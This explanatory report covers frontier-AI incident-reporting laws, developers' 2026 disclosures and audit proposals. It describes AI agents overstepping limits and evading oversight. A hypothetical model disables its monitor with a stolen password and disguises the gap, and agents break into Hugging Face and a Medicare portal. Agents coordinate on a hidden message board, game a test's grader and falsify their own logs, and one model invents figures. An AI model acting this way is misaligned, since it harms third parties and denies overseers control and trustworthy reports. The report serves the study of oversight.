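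| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

The information on Illinois fines comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a software vendor. In all three states, the deadline for reporting an incident drops to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California and New York also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

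### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It is any of the following:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
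- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

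Three of the four categories apply only if someone has been harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this limit among the changes that narrowed SB 53 in the legislature. Under the European Code, a signatory has to report the same theft within five days.

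The remaining category covers near misses, which are often the most useful reports for a regulator because there is still time to act. But the developer has to judge whether an episode increased catastrophic risk "materially", so it can be as lenient with itself as managers of listed companies can be when they classify control weaknesses.

### Duties to look and duties to report

Most of the American provisions govern how a developer discloses what it already knows. It must report incidents, publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

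SB 53 requires large developers to examine themselves mainly through the frontier AI framework, a document in which each developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must then comply with its framework.

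Under SB 53, AI developers write their own safety frameworks, much as meat processors write their own safety plans. But unlike the meat rule, SB 53 sets no minimum standard for how often or how carefully a developer must examine itself. A framework that promises to review internal activity "as appropriate" addresses the subject but commits the company to very little. New York requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", which leaves less room for vagueness.

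The rule on internal use has a similar gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The rule requires the developer to report assessments, but whether it must conduct them depends on its framework. California lets the developer choose the alternative schedule, whereas New York's regulator must agree to it.

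The European Code regulates more directly how developers examine their models. According to Kodama and Chen, a signatory's evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and access to the model, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. The signatory should also bring in independent evaluators for each new model unless it is similarly safe to an existing one, or safer. It must track, document and report serious incidents. Its reports must include an analysis of the root cause, while American states require little more than a date, a reason and "a short and plain statement".

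California also relies on employees to notice when nobody is looking for problems. A large developer must let staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents raise concerns anonymously. It must update the person who raised a concern every month on what it has done, and inform its directors every quarter. These employees can also go to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Boeing's inspectors might have used such a right, but the law does not require employees to report their concerns.

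### Two months of unread logs

Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Suppose that on March 1, 2028, engineers at a large developer ask an internally deployed model to speed up software tests. The model finds an administrator's password, uses it without permission to switch off the program that monitors it, and makes the gap in monitoring look like a crash. The incident hurts no one, and a backup log records it. Nobody reads the log until April 30, when an engineer immediately sees what happened.

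If the model had used the password openly, the company would not have to report the episode to the states, because nobody was injured and the model would have deceived no one. But the model did deceive its developer, and this example assumes the company also accepts that the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The table includes the federal FRONTIER Act, which is only a proposal.

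| | When the deadline starts | Report due | Can the authority punish the failure to read the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | May 15 | If its framework promised a review |
| New York | It concludes that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | May 3 | If its framework promised a review |
| Illinois | It knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | May 3 | If its framework promised a review |
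| EU | It becomes aware that its model was involved | May 5, if this was a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the Act covers the model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | It knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | May 3 | If its framework promised a review |

All of these deadlines start on April 30, two months after the model switched off its monitor. The developer could report in California 75 days after the event and still be on time.

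The wording matters if the company is slow to decide whether the episode qualifies. Suppose its lawyers take until May 20 to conclude that it does. The delay would not extend the deadline in New York or Illinois, because the engineer already had the facts. In California, the company could argue that it discovered a "critical safety incident" only on May 20, and that its report was not due until June 4.

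An authority might argue that the company knew earlier if, for example, the monitoring program had emailed the security team a warning on March 1. But the reporting rules in the three states have no presumption like the CPSC's that a firm knows what a diligent investigation would have found, so a developer that doesn't read its logs gets more time to report than one that reads them daily.

Whether the company can be punished for the two months of neglect alone depends on what it promised. If its framework said that staff would review internal logs every week, the company broke that promise and could be fined in all three states. If the framework was vague, an attorney general would have a much weaker case. Illinois could not have enforced the framework if this had happened in 2027, because the state's framework requirement begins in 2028.

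The European position is less clear. The Act covers models deployed in the EU, so a model used only inside an American office may fall outside it. If the Act does apply, the duty to track serious incidents gives the Commission grounds to act against a company that had no working review, regardless of what its framework promised.

### Late reports about medical devices

American medical device makers have long worked under a deadline of this kind. They generally have 30 days after learning of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction to report it to the Food and Drug Administration. Everhart and colleagues (2025) studied about 4.4 million of these reports in the BMJ article *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*. About 71 percent arrived within 30 days, about 9 percent took more than 180 days, and about 15 percent had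 missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

The study measured these delays from the date when the manufacturer learned of the event. It could not measure how long an injury went unnoticed before then, or count injuries that no manufacturer reported. The manufacturers supplied the dates, and some may have recorded a later date than the true one.

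An AI regulator would have even less information. The state laws require an incident report to give the date of the incident, but not the date the developer discovered it. In the example, California would receive a report on May 15 about an incident on March 1. It could not tell from the report whether the company had read the log on April 30 or had known since March 2. The regulator would have to ask, and would need the company's own records to check the answer.

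### Fines and what they can achieve

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, and 0.005 percent for one with yearly revenue of $20 billion. The EU could fine the second developer up to $600 million.

The American maximum also depends on how a court counts violations. If the developer promised a weekly review and missed eight of them, a court might count one violation or eight. For one violation, California, New York and Illinois could each seek up to $1 million, for a total of $3 million. For eight, California could seek up to $8 million, and New York and Illinois up to $22 million each, for a total of $52 million.

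Suppose a thorough review of internal logs costs $10 million a year. On the narrow count, a developer would save money by skipping the review even if it were certain to be caught. On the broad count, it would save money only if the chance of being caught were below about 19 percent. Developers also have reasons besides fines to read the logs. A model that evades monitoring could sabotage the company's own work or leak its secrets, and customers may leave a developer that loses control of its models. The easiest way for a developer to avoid fines is to promise less in its framework. The main obstacle is publicity, because a developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

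A developer that does look may also incriminate itself, as Coors did. The engineer who reads the log on April 30 finds both a reportable incident and evidence that the company ignored its own framework for two months. Neither California nor New York promises a lower fine to a developer that finds and discloses its own violation, although the fine depends on how serious the violation was. Both states do exempt incident reports from public records requests, which reduces the downside of coming forward.

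Needless reports seem a smaller risk with AI developers than with banks. Only a few developers are large enough to face the fines, and the definition of an incident is narrow, so regulators are unlikely to receive more reports than they can read. A developer in doubt might well file to be safe, though, since a report is short and confidential.

### Who audits the developers

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the rules on frameworks, risk summaries and truthful statements. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, unredacted, but the developer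 may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises.

In the example, an auditor could ask for proof of the weekly reviews and discover that eight were missing. Audits would therefore make it riskier to promise a review and then skip it. A developer that had promised little could still pass, because the auditor checks compliance with the framework and the Act, and neither necessarily requires a good search. The audit section also doesn't cover the separate rules on reporting incidents, so an auditor would mainly check whether the developer handled incidents as it had promised in its framework.

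The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The ban on fees that depend on results removes the crudest form of pressure, but the developer may still decline to rehire a strict auditor the following year. Illinois does not assign auditors at random or back-check their work. The developer also receives the report first and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The copy it must give the state is also redacted.

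California considered requiring audits before Illinois did. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. The delay was meant to give AI auditors time to grow, since an analysis for the California State Assembly called them a "nascent industry". The final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. In September 2026 the state turned to regulating the auditors. SB 813, which the governor approved on September 9 (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)), requires a state agency, by January 2028, to certify organizations that can test AI models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law seems to require developers to hire any of these auditors.

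Auditors may struggle to stay independent when testing is expensive, because an auditor that can't afford it depends on the goodwill of the company it is examining. METR's investigation of one incident in 2026 used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to an article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

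### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would go further than any state law. It drops the requirement of death or injury, so developers would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If skipping the promised reviews counted as one continuing violation, the developer in the example could face up to $60 million in penalties after 60 days.

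The bill would also cover companies that spend heavily but sell little. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois.

The largest developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, a judgment Illinois auditors do not have to make. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. A vague framework would be much less useful to the developer, because the verifier could report that the framework was too weak.

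A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives it a strong reason to search for weaknesses, but also a reason to list every conceivable one, which would be a form of defensive filing. The government might then struggle to tell which of 200 listed weaknesses the verifier considered dangerous.

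The bill does not appear to have become law by early October 2026, so the federal government was relying mainly on a promise from the industry. On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, so a company that skipped its audit would risk embarrassment but no fine. Gizmodo reported that Trump named Jay Clayton on October 4 to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but it is too early to tell whether this will lead anyone to check that the companies keep their promises.

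### Support, opposition and the first figures

Supporters of these laws argue that voluntary disclosure has been too uneven. California's legislators found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, argued in *AI Safety Newsletter #63* that governments need to be alerted to critical incidents. Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

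Different rules in 50 states would certainly be a burden, but so far the three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. All three also allow a developer to meet their incident reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. Some critics object to states regulating AI at all. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act soon after a White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

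Others think the laws are too weak. Lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest". New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). California also cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

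OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and a trade group opposed it, according to da Costa in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Legislators amended the bill to answer concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, and delayed its main requirements from 2027 to 2028 (The X Radio). The delay leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will require, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

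There is little evidence yet of how these laws work in practice. No fine under SB 53 or the European rules for these models seems to be public. From January 2027, California will publish anonymous summaries of incident reports that combine all developers. New York will do the same from January 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. If California reports no incidents in its first year, one possible reason is that nothing the developers found met the legal definition of an incident, which usually requires somebody to have been hurt.

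## How AI developers found and disclosed their own incidents in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during internal training or tests. Nobody seems to have been injured, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. The disclosures are therefore evidence of how hard developers look for incidents, and what they admit, when they face little legal pressure.

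### Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own, broke into its servers between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

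The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI published a detailed timeline in a technical report in August. On July 17, the day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face again on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21.

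OpenAI disclosed what had happened quickly once it understood it, but it had missed several chances to understand it sooner. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were again using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. They took the store offline, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. The events that led to the Hugging Face attack began on July 8.

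OpenAI looked for problems in June and found one, but its staff misjudged how serious it was. More monitoring alone would not have changed the decision of June 27, because the on-call staff already had the relevant facts. Members of Boeing's inspection unit also knew of a danger, but the people who could have acted on it never learned of it.

OpenAI had also put its search effort in the wrong place. It uses software to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had applied this mostly to models its staff used for coding, not to research tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but staff can still dismiss an alert, as they did in June. To address this, the company now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is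 false.

Some critics also dispute OpenAI's description of the event. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that describing the AI as acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from the company, because people had decided to switch off the safeguards (WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026)). A firm that blames the model may, when it examines itself, look for faults in the model's training and overlook the decisions of its own staff.

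### A breach that Australia might never have found

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records of past training and tests for similar behaviour. It discovered that an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

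OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on papers the Australian government released in November. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on September 10. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19, and the government made it public on September 24, 14 weeks after the breach and two weeks after OpenAI's email. Staff can be slow to act on even a prompt report if it doesn't sound urgent and goes to an inbox they check once a day.

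Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). American makers of consumer goods normally get 10 working days for such checks, but OpenAI took at least 29 days.

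Kwon also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why its own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Incidents that OpenAI did not announce

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there, reconstructed the deleted pages and published a report on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

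Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki posts for weeks. The company responded that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*). It also said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, in which a model does things its developer did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that an attack on a company differs from odd posts on a wiki, but points out that OpenAI had signed the European Code, which sets reporting deadlines. The posts may not have been serious enough to fall under the Code.

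OpenAI later widened its definition. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by September 25 the company was notifying outside organizations about "agent spam" (unwanted posts that someone has to clean up) as well as break-ins. This change may partly explain the growing number of notices.

Other developers also disclosed incidents late. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier may have led Anthropic to check its own records, although the timing alone cannot prove it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported similar incidents months after they happened.

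The table shows how long each stage took, counting the Hugging Face attack from July 11.

| Case | What brought it to light | Event to developer's discovery | Discovery to telling the affected party | Event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | The victim's announcement, then an internal alert | 9 days | Same day | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI's search of old records | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
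| German wiki (OpenAI) | Outside researchers | Unclear | Unclear | Months |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | Anthropic's announcement | Unclear | Unclear | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

OpenAI disclosed its role fastest in the case where the victim had already gone to the police and the public.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to assist its lawyers and validate the main findings of its investigation. It also gave access to three people from AI safety organizations: two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. The three, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26.

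The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six. They accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They questioned nine researchers in some depth. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They also found that many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI had first described the attack more generally, as an attempt to get secret information for cheating on the test.

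In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified some records of their own actions. All the cases the reviewers noticed were small experiments, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones. Falsification by the thing being audited is a new difficulty for auditors, since a factory chimney cannot alter their readings.

The reviewers also tested whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The reviewers picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the agents that sent them appeared in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This check would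 probably have revealed whether OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of an important group of agents. But OpenAI also supplied the messages, so the check would not have worked if the company had removed those agents' messages as well.

The review was narrow. It answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, which did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The review did not cover the warnings in May or the decision on June 27 to let a test continue. These events matter most for judging how well OpenAI examines itself, and the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

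OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although the reviewers could state whether anything important was missing. One passage it removed was about how the main model had been trained. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them.

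According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including what in a model's training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) said he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI gave outsiders a great deal of sensitive material at short notice but also had a say in what they could ask and publish, which Boeing did not have in the federal investigation of its door plug.

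### Regular self-assessments

Developers also assess their models routinely, without waiting for an incident. A system card is a document, usually published with a new model, that describes what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had also set that threshold. The company's safety policy, rewritten in February 2026, also relies on separate risk reports.

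A company can report bad news in such assessments. According to Fortune, OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra found that the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. This is worrying for self-examination because OpenAI's improved monitoring depends on reading that reasoning.

On September 16 OpenAI introduced a framework for regularly publishing reports of misalignment. Employees can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to investigate. OpenAI published six cases that day, the earliest from October 2025. In one, a model looking up earnings in a California county used someone's exposed access key without permission, and invented the figures when it couldn't find them.

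OpenAI had discovered that case and at least two others on May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so it took 114 days to publish them. The shared date suggests that a deliberate search found them. OpenAI published another case only 38 days after discovering it on August 9.

The six cases did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks. OpenAI cautioned that the six did not represent the full range or severity of what its framework covers, and firms that used the EPA's Audit Policy also disclosed mostly minor violations. But OpenAI had a good reason to wait to disclose the breach, because publishing a weakness in a government website can help attackers and Services Australia was still investigating. An official at the agency planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach without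 the agency's consent.

METR and Redwood Research reviewed a single incident, so their work does not show whether OpenAI chooses cases for its regular reports fairly.

### Why the developers came forward

In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing the attack quickly once it knew, but notes that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the authorities. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly expect its role to stay hidden for long and had little to gain from silence. Its quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence of candour.

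The Medicare case is better evidence, since OpenAI could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. But it sent its email six days after the wiki report showed that outsiders could trace its agents, so fear of exposure may have mattered as much as a sense of duty.

The cases give clearer evidence about effort. OpenAI held records of the Medicare breach for weeks before it searched them. Information Age reported that by early October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of data. The review went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Two days of this search cost as much as California's maximum fine for one violation, so the threat of such fines is unlikely to explain the spending. A public scandal and the need to keep the trust of governments and customers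 seem more likely causes. This is one company, however, and a smaller developer might not be able to afford the same search.

The search also made OpenAI look worse, as the number of organizations it had notified grew from dozens by late September to more than 100 by the time of the hearing. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorized access to Australian government systems and found none. He may well be right, but without knowing how thoroughly Anthropic searched, nobody can tell whether its models behaved better than OpenAI's or its search missed more.

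Official inquiries could make developers less willing to search for their own incidents. An Australian task force is examining whether the Medicare breach broke the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and Alabama has opened an investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Reuters reported on September 30 that an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, had confirmed an industry-wide probe covering OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Axios reported that the FTC probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it.

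If Australia punished OpenAI based on facts the company had volunteered, other developers would face the same problem as Coors. The government could instead follow Arlen and Kraakman's approach, with a basic penalty for the breach and an extra one for reporting it late.

Australia is considering a duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities within days of detecting such activity. With a deadline of a few days, the government could have learned of the Medicare breach in August instead of September. But a deadline that ran from the developer's discovery would have given OpenAI no reason to search its records in June.

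## How an internal safety audit at an AI developer could work

A safety auditor who asked which AI agents OpenAI monitored might have found the gap in its monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers have proposed audits by a developer's own staff and by outsiders, and in autumn 2026 two developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### An audit team that answers to the board

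*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) begins with a problem for boards of directors in any industry. The board is responsible for overseeing risk, but its outside members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The executive in charge of risk reports how large the risks are. The head of internal audit reports separately to the board, usually through its audit committee, on how far the board can trust those estimates.

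At an AI developer, the auditors could check whether staff test for the right dangerous capabilities, whether security measures work, and whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework. They could also sit in when researchers discuss test results, because people who want to release a model may play down bad results. An engineer with a concern could bring it to the audit team without going through a manager or revealing secrets outside the company. When Schuett wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have such a team.

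*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices for an audit, which can examine a model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Testing a model, for example to see whether it can help with a cyberattack, gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly and few people can do the work. The surrounding systems, such as logging, access controls and incident response, change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors already know how to test them. Examining decision-making, for example by checking who may approve a release, is cheapest, but a company with good committees can still have bad systems. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but left known software flaws unrepaired.

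An audit team of employees can read sensitive material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may not trust its conclusions. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. Very few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett would train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who don't officially report to them. Boeing's inspectors had a similar problem when their former supervisors could still affect their pay.

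The value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditors are allowed to see. Policies show what a company intends, interviews and incident records show what its staff do, and logs show whether the technical controls work. Auditors who can't see the logs should offer only limited assurance about those controls. Professional auditors normally audit high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. They suggest adding quick reviews after incidents, each lasting six to eight weeks, and automated checks of the most important systems.

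### Outside auditors and four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an internal audit team is too dependent on the company to convince outsiders by itself. They want independent auditors with access to confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. These auditors should look at the whole company, because a good result for one product can be misleading. For example, a developer may control its public chatbot carefully while giving an unreleased research model much broader permissions.

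The four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they may still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
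| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, full safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

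Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Audits at these levels can catch carelessness but would often miss fraud, because the auditors have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Level 4 is for situations where nobody can make that assumption, such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

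### Risk reports on models in internal use

Developers often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report would have to argue that using the model is safe.

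The audit would cover two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses it. For each threat, the developer would assess means, motive and opportunity. For example, if the developer is worried that a model might copy itself to an outside server, the model's hacking skill could count as means, signs that it pursues its own goals as motive, and unmonitored internet access as opportunity.

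Maheshwari and colleagues designed a single reporting format to satisfy California, New York and the European Code. Details about insider threats would go mainly to regulators, in confidence. A common format would make it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward subject, but the developer would still write its own report, so an auditor would need to test the evidence behind it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

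On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could matter. Outside testers had often seen only the final version of a model shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't learn about just by testing the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants embedded evaluators to check developers' specific safety claims and publish the results (*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

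Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

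Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

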